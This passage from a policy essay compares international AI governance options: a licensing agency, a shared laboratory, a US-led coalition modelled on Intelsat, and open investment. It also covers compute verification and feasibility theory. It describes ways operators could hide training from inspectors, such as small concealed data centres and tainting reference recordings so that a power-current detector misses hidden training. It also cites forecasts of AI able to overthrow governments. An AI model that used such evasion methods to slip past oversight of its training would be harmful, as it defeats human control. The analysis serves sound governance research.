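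Influence over those rules therefore matters more to most states than the licence itself. Trager and colleagues would reserve places on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, much as the IAEA reserves ten for the leaders in nuclear technology. They would also give other states places, but do not say how many. If the leaders could outvote everyone else, the IAIO would be open to all states but not inclusive. The IAIO would also monitor companies for governments that could not afford their own regulator, which would make certification cheaper but leave those governments reliant on its staff.

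Chip denial raises a harder problem because, as Belfield admits, critics could accuse the Secure Chips Agreement of the same unfairness as the NPT, which divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Belfield replies that American export controls already cut some countries off from chips, and the agreement would at least give them a way to regain access.

That reply works only if a country that meets the standard receives chips. Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for exports but probably not sufficient, because exporting states have other reasons for refusing. A country could then accept the rules, pass the audit and still be unable to train a frontier model, which is roughly its position under a club. To avoid this, exporters would have to give up the right to refuse certified countries on political grounds, and neither proposal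 requires that.

Denying chips would also affect countries unevenly. The United States and its allies control the chip supply, so other states could hardly withhold chips from American companies. China has begun to train competitive models on its own chips. The sanction would be most effective against countries that import their chips and have no frontier developer, but these are the least likely to break the rules. Import bans are fairer in this respect because a large market such as the EU could refuse American AI products, though this would be expensive for a region that relies on them.

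Chinese institutions object to the controls themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), written mainly by researchers in China, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. It argues that export controls and "technological blockades" make countries less willing and able to cooperate on safety. One of the programme's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal, so universal rules have some support in both China and the West, although enforcing them through chips may not.

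A kill switch in every exported chip would worsen the dispute. Ansari doubts that many states would accept one controlled by a few chip-producing countries. A possible compromise would require several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Agency, laboratory or network

Some advocates of binding limits on AI argued in 2026 that governments should build an equivalent of the IAEA before a "CERN for AI". In their view, safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not supply. They argued that a laboratory governments might realistically fund would add a developer to the race, while ending the race through a laboratory would require a pause and a merger of the leading companies, which is much harder than creating a regulator. They would start with a treaty that set "red lines", limits no developer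 may cross, and then create a body to verify compliance. They also point out that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for something like the IAEA.

The argument about the order of work is persuasive, because even MAGIC, as a monopoly laboratory, would need inspectors to make sure that nobody else was training large models, and so would depend on much of what the agency would do. The precedents are less clear. The EU passed its AI Act before setting up the office that helps enforce it, but the IAEA opened in 1957, about a decade before the NPT. Company leaders who endorse an agency in general have also not agreed to let it refuse them a licence.

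In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) questions whether the world needs a new central institution. The article responds to a call led by Finland and Norway for stronger controls on frontier AI. Komaitis agrees that testing should be mandatory, but thinks governments first need more people who can test models without relying on the companies that build them.

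The model is the internet, which has no single regulator. Separate bodies set technical standards and coordinate addresses. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, countries, companies and universities formed their own emergency teams, and in 1990 a forum began connecting them. Komaitis wants AI evaluation institutes to develop the same way, with accreditation, secure access to models, and methods for comparing a test in London with one in Nairobi. Local institutes might also notice problems that distant ones would miss, such as failures in a particular language.

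A network would spread expertise more widely than a single agency, and it could begin before a treaty. But emergency teams cooperate easily because they all want to repair the same fault. A developer that fails a safety test may want to release its model anyway, and its government may agree. A network can publish the result, but someone with legal authority has to stop the release. The two ideas are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because Belfield's agency would grow out of a network of institutes and the IAIO would leave most of the work to national regulators.

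### What inspectors can and cannot check

Any of these arrangements would need verification, a way for states to check that others keep to the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors: confirming that declared computing is what its operator says it is, and making sure that nobody is running a large undeclared project.

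Small data centres are easier to hide than large ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because such sites need large and distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Researchers have used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

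Whether this is good enough depends on the licence threshold. If 10,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need four years to match Grok 4. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident that no small hidden site was training at today's frontier, but not that everyone was obeying a limit of 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule one out, and it could match Grok 4 in about five months. The problem will get worse as better algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous abilities require.

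Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. For declared data centres, inspections, cloud companies' billing records and electricity monitoring are available now. They show roughly how much computing a site does and for whom, but give much weaker evidence of what the chips are computing. Meters built into chips could count operations directly, but would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. For now, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on developers' own figures.

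A recent experiment suggests that outside sensors could fill part of the gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program that learned only from those recordings then caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work on the test day, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

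The test used a single chip and a very small model. At the same error rate, a site with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine signals or check a sample. An operator could also cheat while the inspectors made their reference recordings. In one test, mixing 18 five-second samples of training among the 340 permitted ones used to set the alarm level made the program miss one form of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

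Devices that record the data passing in and out of a cluster could provide separate evidence, but the design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is still schematic. Baker and colleagues expect technical checks on and around the chips to remain open to cheating until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer or government.

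A licensing threshold based on computing power would miss some ways of developing models. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power, so a developer could add new abilities without having to apply for another licence. Developers can also use a large model to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Licensing would cover the large model's training, but only if the regulator knew about it. Tests before each release would cover more of these cases, but not models that a company or government kept for its own use.

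Limits on research would be even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that testing new ideas requires computing power and that few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both. Automated research would make monitoring the people less useful.

Compliance does not establish that a model is safe. Inspectors may confirm that a developer stayed below a computing limit or passed a required test, but Baker and colleagues stress that governments still have to work out which limits and tests address the danger.

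## The case that only a coalition led by the United States is realistic

A shared laboratory and a licensing agency would both need American cooperation. The laboratory, MAGIC, would have to end American companies' frontier projects, and the agency would need the power to refuse those companies a licence. Defenders of a club doubt that any American government would give such powers to a body in which other countries could outvote it. If they are right, the realistic alternatives to a club are a project run by the US government alone or private development by American companies, and other countries would have less influence over either than over a club.

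### A coalition of democracies or the United Nations

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this case in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which also contains the draft treaty discussed earlier. He judges a project run by a coalition of democracies more feasible than one led by the United Nations, less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, and less likely to require concessions to authoritarian governments. He also judges it less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a conflict. He lists political feasibility first among the things a project needs.

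This comparison leaves out some inclusive designs. An international laboratory, such as CERN, need not answer to the Security Council, so the point about deadlock applies only to global projects that do. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the same note, also distinguishes such projects from an international standards agency. MacAskill therefore does not show that the coalition is more feasible than a universal licensing agency.

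In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider a scenario in which AI begins to improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI gains overwhelming power, and the project's governing board could become something like a world government. They give three reasons for preferring a coalition of democracies to global democracy in that scenario, but do not claim that a coalition is best all things considered.

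Their first reason is that pushing for global democracy could backfire, because the United States might refuse and build AGI alone. Their second is that widening representation adds proportionally less once a government already represents hundreds of millions of people. Moving from a single ruler to a government representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. Comparing ratios is a reasonable way to think about the variety of moral views in a project, which is their main concern, but it is a poor measure of how many people have someone to defend their interests, because the last step adds more than 7 billion people.

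The third reason is the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join a coalition, the figure was 31%. This evidence is indirect because governments, not respondents, would cast the votes, but a regime open to all states would certainly include autocracies.

MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model to show why several democracies are safer than one. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize control, and four leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, which would be wrong if the same political movement came to power in several countries. It also assumes that the countries share control, and much of the protection disappears if one government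 can decide most matters alone.

Their objection to equal votes is harder to answer. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That would be difficult to defend as democratic and even harder to get through Congress. But an inclusive regime could instead weight its votes, for example partly by population, without giving any one country a majority.

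### Intelsat for AGI

Under MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, the founders would be the United States and eight allies. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, despite being home to TSMC, because leaving it out at first might make China more willing to take part. China would not be a founder either, because MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The resulting lead is meant to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. Non-members in good standing would receive equity and access to models, while other non-members would lose AI-related trade with members.

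Several features are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept these kill switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries can secure most of the benefits of an international project by influencing a few decisions, while the United States runs it from day to day.

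Voting power follows equity. The plan gives 52% to the United States, 15% to the other founders and 23% to later investors. It reserves the remaining 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, even India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive less than 1% of the total. A country would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board.

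Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The nine founders together have 67%, which is enough by only a third of a point. If one of the founders other than the United States objected, and it had their average share of 1.9%, the remaining eight would have 65.1% and would need votes from later members. Later members would therefore have influence only when the founders disagreed.

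The smaller founders are better protected. Six of the nine have to agree, so any four could block a decision even if the United States found enough votes elsewhere. The United States could block any major decision by itself, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes.

The draft treaty, however, omits the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. This matters because companies and individuals may buy equity but not vote, and the treaty does not settle whether their equity counts in the total. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, so the 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes when non-members hold it. The result depends heavily on how these shares are treated:

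| Equity counted in the total | United States alone | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| All except 23 points held by companies and individuals | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | 100% |

In the last two cases, the United States could make every major decision without any foreign votes. Its share of the vote would pass two-thirds once companies and individuals held 22 of the 23 points, or only 12 if the equity for countries in good standing did not vote. It might even start above two-thirds, because later members would buy their equity in stages and none of the 23 points would have been sold at first. Restoring the founders' condition would solve this problem, which could otherwise leave the other founders with no power over the few decisions they joined to influence.

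### Whether Washington would accept a coalition

The United States would give up some control even under these terms, so MacAskill has to explain why it would agree. Partners could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee the project priority access to chips. They could also apply pressure. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, and allies could close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, as Europe did with Airbus.

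MacAskill admits that many such demands are unlikely to be met today. He expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it could leave them powerless. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which would make a coalition less likely. He has also become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

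The case for the coalition depends on the United States becoming willing to share control with eight allies, which has not happened. A crisis severe enough to change that might also make the United States more willing to negotiate with China or accept a strong licensing agency. A fair comparison would assume the same political conditions for the coalition and the inclusive regime.

MacAskill's argument for haste is also uncertain. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which governments might struggle to fund a larger one. The figures that Abecassis and colleagues use for the Oxford blueprint would put the cost at about $38 billion in 2030. If those figures are more accurate, governments have more time to negotiate.

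Belfield proposes another version of the coalition, a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, ASML and OpenAI. It would follow the example of the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies share the cost in return for different levels of access. The partners would first buy enough chips for one frontier training run. If this pilot succeeded, they would build larger clusters, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

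Allies would have less formal power than under Intelsat for AGI. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could object or leave. Leaving is a useful threat while the project still needs Dutch machines or Japanese materials, but much less so once it has them. After the Second World War, the United States refused Britain and Canada access to the bomb even though both had taken part in the Manhattan Project.

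Belfield ranks the allied partnership against private development and a project run by one nation:

| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Non-adversarial | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

Belfield ranks the allied partnership last on feasibility and recommends it for its other qualities. These rankings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are a problem for anyone who prefers a coalition because it is realistic. The ranking does not include an inclusive project. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has great military value and the risk of espionage is high.

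### Starting with a small group

Scholars of international cooperation often argue that small groups can reach deeper agreements, ones that require members to change more of what they do. Each additional government brings its own objections, and if all must accept the same terms, the least willing one can weaken the terms for everyone. A few like-minded governments can set strict rules first and then admit others that accept those rules as they stand, so the agreement can grow without becoming weaker.

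Forethought applies this argument to AGI. A small group should negotiate faster and make decisions more easily, and it would face fewer legal restrictions on sharing sensitive technology. Other countries could join later with less access. Forethought acknowledges the main drawback: leaving out China and other competitors could make a race or a war more likely.

Keeping the group small may not matter so much. The trade-off between the number of members and the depth of their commitments is weaker when members can accept different duties, as they could under an agency that inspected only countries with large data centres. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the aviation convention in about a month, while the first agreement on Intelsat took two years after Congress authorised it. Aviation was less divisive than AI, but the comparison suggests that shared interests can matter more than the number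 of governments negotiating.

A deep agreement can also fail if it leaves out a country whose participation it needs. Nine allies could ban frontier training outside their joint project and comply fully, but still face competition from Chinese developers. The founders may also grow attached to their privileges and later resist sharing them. Defenders of the club cite Intelsat as historical evidence that such a club can widen.

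### How Intelsat widened between 1964 and 1973

Within a month of passing its satellite law in August 1962, the United States decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay, and it wanted to deal directly with European governments, which had their own cable and radio networks to protect. But it also wanted to keep control, and developing countries were likely to want one vote per country. The United States therefore chose a small group partly to get favourable terms, and not only to move quickly.

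Fifteen countries signed the interim INTELSAT agreement on 20 August 1964, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), and it took effect immediately for eleven of them. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, could join, according to the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The list of parties in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) shows that more than 60 states, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia, had accepted the permanent agreement by the time it took effect in February 1973.

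| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, never less than about half | No more than 40% |
| Votes needed for important decisions | The United States plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all board members but three |
| Could the United States block a decision alone? | Yes | No |
| Body with one vote per country | None | An assembly of all member states |
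| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition |

Intelsat expanded its membership long before it spread control more widely. The interim terms limited all newcomers together to 17% of the votes. If they used all of it, the American share would fall from 61% to 50.6%, still a majority. A country or group of countries also needed at least 1.5% of the votes to sit on the governing committee. For more than eight years, Intelsat resembled the AGI proposal in that nearly any country could join but the United States could not lose its veto.

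The permanent terms changed this. The United States could still prevent the others from reaching two-thirds of the votes, but all but three of the board members could now pass a decision regardless of their voting shares. The United States therefore needed three other members to join it in blocking a decision. Small countries could also form regional groups, and up to five groups could each have a seat even if their members' combined investment was tiny. The new assembly gave each state one vote on amendments and some other matters, but it could only make recommendations on general policy.

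This is good evidence that a club can share power later, and that the United States has accepted less than a majority in an organisation it created. But the change was slow. The interim agreement aimed for permanent terms by January 1970. Negotiations began in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971, which entered into force almost two years later. The interim terms stayed in effect until then. The American negotiators had wanted them to last as long as possible, to make the most of their country's technological lead.

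Other governments had some protection against endless delay. The 1964 agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent terms, and those terms had to be open to every ITU member and give all parties a chance to shape general policy. Everyone also expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' bargaining position.

An AGI coalition might develop in the opposite direction. Its draft treaty sets a date for permanent terms, which could be as late as five years after AGI, but no principles for them. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that by then the project might be powerful enough to ignore everyone outside it. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to give up influence if its lead is growing. Countries that wanted the bargain Intelsat's members received would have to write the later voting rules into the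 first treaty.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during this period. In 1971 it launched its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did little harm to Intelsat. China joined Intelsat in August 1977, thirteen years after the interim agreement and eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect. An AGI coalition could not wait thirteen years for China to join, because a Chinese frontier project outside the coalition would keep the race going.

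### Buying shares in AI companies

Another proposal, known as open global investment, would leave AGI development to companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The companies would operate under their host government's safety rules, and that government would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares. One version has several leading companies, and another has only one, perhaps with a 20% limit on any one country's holding.

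The main attraction of this approach is that it relies mostly on existing institutions. Companies already build the most capable models, and property rights are older and better tested than any new treaty organisation. Foreign investors would profit from AGI, which might give their governments less reason to race. Supporters accept that a UN project could be more inclusive, but doubt that the people who now hold power and money would back one.

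They also argue that open investment is fairer than a purely American project. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.89 for global wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. It would be about 0.96 for a project that served all Americans equally and nobody else, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Taxes on the companies' profits could make open investment fairer still by paying for public services in many countries.

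The advantage is small and is again measured against an American monopoly. A regime that gave everyone an equal stake would score 0. Ownership may also be a poor measure of control. In one illustration, special shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If special shares made up 1% of the total, their holders would have 91% of the votes. The host government could still block new models, vet staff or stop exports, whatever the shareholders wanted.

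A poor country's government or a charity could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, but influence would still depend on buying shares. Several companies would also keep racing each other, which is the problem a laboratory or an agency is meant to address. This option is the closest to the present arrangement and does the least to solve that problem.

### Whether open entry makes a club inclusive

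Intelsat for AGI invites almost everyone, but not on equal terms. Later members cannot become founders, and together they can never buy more than 23% of the votes. Open global investment has no fixed group of founding countries, but it makes influence depend on wealth and leaves the host government in charge.

MacAskill calls his group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is not happy about it. He argues that it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any meaningful control, when the alternative is one nation making all the decisions. His argument assumes, as he states in a footnote, that the project cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence than he gives it.

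The first claim is hard to dispute for a project that aims to be the world's only frontier developer. The second is much less certain. In Intelsat, the United States began with 61% of the votes and later accepted a limit of 40%, without a veto of its own. The stakes were lower than they would be for AI, and the United States had already made the early decisions it cared about most. Still, MacAskill's proposal follows Intelsat's 1964 terms, and the organisation became far more inclusive than that under its 1973 terms.

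## How likely an alternative must be before it counts

Many people who prefer a club agree that an inclusive regime would be fairer but object that it is not feasible. Buchanan and Keohane make feasibility part of their comparative-benefit condition without defining it, so it is hard to tell when this objection succeeds. Some philosophers have since defined feasibility as a constraint that a proposal either meets or fails to meet, and others as a matter of degree.

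### Hard limits

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, starts from an idea in economics, the boundary between what an economy can and cannot produce with its labour, materials and machines. Wiens adds technology, institutions and people's capacity for motivation to these inputs. A proposal is feasible only if people could assemble everything it needs, starting from what they have now. They can convert one resource into another, as when a government spends money on training inspectors, or invest some now to have more later, but they have to meet all the requirements together. A country that could afford a frontier data centre or a large inspectorate, but not both, could not carry out a plan that needed both.

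A shared laboratory or a licensing agency is logically and physically possible, so the hard limits that matter are missing resources, which depend on the design and the date. The European Future AI Initiative's planned computing allowance is too small to train a frontier model in 2027, but its seven member states could afford to buy more. MAGIC, the proposed global monopoly, could take over existing data centres, so lack of agreement is a bigger obstacle for it than lack of equipment.

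A licensing agency depends more on verification technology. It would have to wait years for meters built into chips, but it could start with inspections and billing records.

Some version of each institution therefore passes Wiens's test, but hard limits exclude very little. Southwood points out in *The feasibility issue* that winning ten different lotteries in a day would also pass, because probability plays no part in the test. Wiens offers it only as a minimum requirement. Taking motivation into account could make it stricter, since a plan would fail if no available incentive could get the necessary governments to accept it. But nobody knows where that limit lies, and Wiens expects estimates of feasibility to be "radically imprecise", especially beyond the medium term.

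### Degrees of feasibility

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, also uses hard limits to exclude proposals, but then ranks the ones that remain. The feasibility of an outcome O is the probability that it will come about if an agent takes the best action open to it:

feasibility of O = P(O | best available action)

Economic systems, political institutions, culture and other people's attitudes can all lower this probability without reducing it to zero.

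The formula assumes that the agent tries. Without that assumption, people could make a proposal infeasible by having no interest in it. Southwood gives the example of Australia, which almost certainly won't invade the tiny island state of Tuvalu but easily could. A global AI laboratory may therefore be feasible even though no major government plans to found one.

The answer also depends on who is trying, because other agents' unwillingness does count against feasibility. In Lawford-Smith's example, Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, but Australia could not easily take them in, because it would need Kim's cooperation. Similarly, a universal licensing agency may be quite feasible for the United States and China acting together, less so for the United States alone, and much less so for Brazil. "The international community" has no probability of success, because it has no common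 procedure for deciding to try. Southwood regards this as a weakness of such accounts, since people in politics often want to know whether a divided group could become able to act together. Getting divided states to that point is most of the difficulty in creating an international regime.

The agency looks more feasible than MAGIC, whoever tries to set them up, because the agency could begin before every state had joined, while MAGIC would fail if either the United States or China refused to join. A laboratory that only some states joined would be even more feasible, but it would not end the race.

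These differences make it easy to judge one proposal by the prospects of another. Southwood describes people who call a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they have only considered a version without higher petrol prices. Someone might likewise dismiss every licensing agency because the US government would not let foreign inspectors into American companies, even though the IAIO would leave those inspections to national regulators. Someone might also make the opposite mistake and treat a small European laboratory as evidence that a global one could succeed.

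Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, argues that no single definition of feasibility is right for every purpose, because people use claims about feasibility to rule options out, compare them, predict events and assign blame. Choosing between a club and an inclusive regime mainly means comparing them, so degrees of feasibility are more useful here than a cutoff between feasible and infeasible.

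Feasibility comes in degrees, with no natural point at which an alternative starts to count. Cowen (2004), in *How Do We Define the Feasible Set?*, concludes that choosing the "best feasible" option always involves trading desirability against feasibility. Cowen borrows Derek Parfit's phrase "war on two fronts" to describe the position of reformers, who tell defenders of the status quo to be more ambitious and tell more ambitious reformers to be realistic. Supporters of MacAskill's coalition are in this position, because the coalition is less likely than leaving AI to private companies. They accept a greater risk of failure in return for a better outcome, so they can't reject an inclusive regime merely because it is less likely than the coalition. They have to argue that the regime's additional benefits are not worth the additional risk.

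Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, warns against fixing a probability below which an option never counts. If a killer will spare your son only if you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, you should draw a card, even though you will probably fail. The case is clear because you lose nothing by drawing. A failed attempt at a global AI treaty could do a great deal of harm, so how likely success must be before the option counts depends on what happens if the attempt fails.

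### First steps and the duty to take them

A claim about feasibility needs a date. Lawford-Smith gives the example of a person who speaks no Portuguese but can enrol in a class today and speak it later. The date matters for institutions because the best choice now can rule out a better one later.

Gilabert compares two first steps, one better in itself and the other more likely to lead to the best outcome. Suppose governments could either found a club or build a network of AI testing institutes open to every state. The club might make AI safer straight away, but the network might be the better choice if it could grow into an inclusive regime and the club could not. Intelsat shows that a club can sometimes widen, so the assumption that the club could not do so needs evidence in each case.

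Gilabert argues that people may have "dynamic duties" to change their circumstances so that a good outcome becomes possible or more likely. Workers did this when they campaigned for the vote and then used it to win minimum pay and shorter hours. Such duties fall on those with the power to make the change. In AI, the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could do most to start the chip registry that Belfield proposes, and the founders of a club could write later voting rules into its first treaty. Starting the registry is the easier duty to defend, because the registry would also be useful under a club.

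First steps can also go wrong. Gilabert notes that an intermediate arrangement may become permanent, violate people's rights or make a catastrophe more likely. A network of testing institutes might let governments claim they had dealt with the problem. Wiens objects more generally that, since nobody can estimate distant possibilities well, there is little reason to expect that aiming at a political ideal will lead to the best achievable result. Reformers, on this view, would do better to study actual failures. This is a good reason to distrust plans with many stages, but less reason to reject a step that is worthwhile even if nothing follows it.

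### The time available

Many forecasters now think there is little time for a sequence of steps. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI good enough to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

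Others expect a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the November forecasters, puts the chance above 50%. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI is best understood as a normal technology unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

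Governments can agree on a treaty quickly, as they did for aviation, but the IAEA needed more than a decade to settle how it would carry out inspections. If the November forecast is right, a new treaty organisation will probably come too late unless something delays the technology first. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. On Erdil's median date, Belfield's agency would have time to go through all five phases.

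These forecasts can change quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had barely moved. Less than three months later, they estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive August model, the chance of so large an effect by then was less than 4%. Governments would be unwise to rely on any single date. Short timelines also count against a club, since it would take time to set up as well.

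### A worked threshold

A simple calculation shows how the required probability depends on the stakes. All the values in it are invented. Suppose an inclusive regime would be worth 100, a club 70, and a failed attempt at an inclusive regime 20, because the race would continue and the chance to found a club would have passed. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is 100p + 20(1 − p). Trying is better than founding the club if

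p > (70 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.625

If governments could still found the club after failing to build the inclusive regime, but the delay and quarrels reduced the club's value to 60, the threshold would fall to (70 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.25. A one in four chance of success would then be enough to break even, even though the inclusive regime would be no better and no more likely to succeed than before.

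| Value after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed to match the club |
|---|---|
| 20 | 62.5% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 65 | 14% |

Much of the loss from the transition would therefore occur only if the wider talks failed, and governments can reduce it. They could set a deadline for the talks, draft the club's treaty while the talks continue, and keep existing safeguards in force until new ones work. Some losses would remain even if the talks succeeded. If they reduced the value of the inclusive regime from 100 to 90, the thresholds would rise to 71% without the fallback and 33% with it.

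Suppose, in the same example, that the inclusive regime could not be ready before 2029 and would count as a failure if AI had surpassed human experts by then. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would have less than a 50% chance of being in time, so without a fallback it could not reach the required 62.5% even if the negotiations were certain to succeed. On Erdil's, it would have an 80% chance of being in time, and the negotiations would need about a 78% chance of success. With the fallback worth 60, the negotiations would need only about a 31% chance on Erdil's forecast and more than 50% on Kokotajlo's. However, a short forecast also makes the fallback less secure, because the club might be too late as well. Both forecasts could prove too short if governments slowed development while they negotiated.

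The example favours the inclusive regime by assuming that a club never improves. If the club had a 30% chance of widening into a regime worth 100, founding it would be worth 79, and the threshold without a fallback would rise from 62.5% to about 74%. But the example also favours the club by treating the club's value as certain, when a club that left out China might fail to stop the race.

That certainty matters even more to someone who cannot estimate p. Gilabert suggests that when the stakes are extremely high and the probabilities unknown, it may be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, this rule always favours the club, because 70 is better than either 20 or 60. If the club's worst outcome were 10, the rule would favour trying for the inclusive regime.

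### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold differs from Buchanan and Keohane's condition. In an expected-value calculation, a large enough benefit can justify attempting an alternative that is almost certain to fail. If the inclusive regime were worth 1,000, a chance of just over 5% would justify the attempt, even without a fallback. Under their condition, an alternative must be feasible however great its benefits, and its transition costs are tested separately. Their condition also concerns an institution's right to rule rather than what governments should attempt. With a 50% chance of success and no fallback, the calculation favours the club, but an alternative with even odds could reasonably count as feasible, so the club's legitimacy might still be in doubt.

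Adding everyone's gains and losses together also hides who bears them. The invented totals could divide as follows:

| | Club members | Other states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive regime | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Club | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Failed attempt | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success needed | 80% | 33% | 62.5% |

If an inclusive regime had a 50% chance of success, other states would gain from attempting it and the club's members would lose. The two sides could agree on all the probabilities and each still call its own position realistic. The members would also be the ones deciding whether to found the club.

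The values also do not show whether unequal rights are bad in themselves. Someone who thinks it wrong for a few states to hold a right that they deny to the rest, even if this makes everyone safer, could deduct 15 points from the club's value. The threshold without a fallback would then fall to about 44%. But even with a deduction, enough safety could still outweigh the wrong. Gilabert holds that it is sometimes unacceptable to sacrifice some people's rights for the benefit of others. If the club's restrictions were a sacrifice of that kind, its higher expected value would not be enough to justify the club.

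## Whether wider membership makes AI less secure

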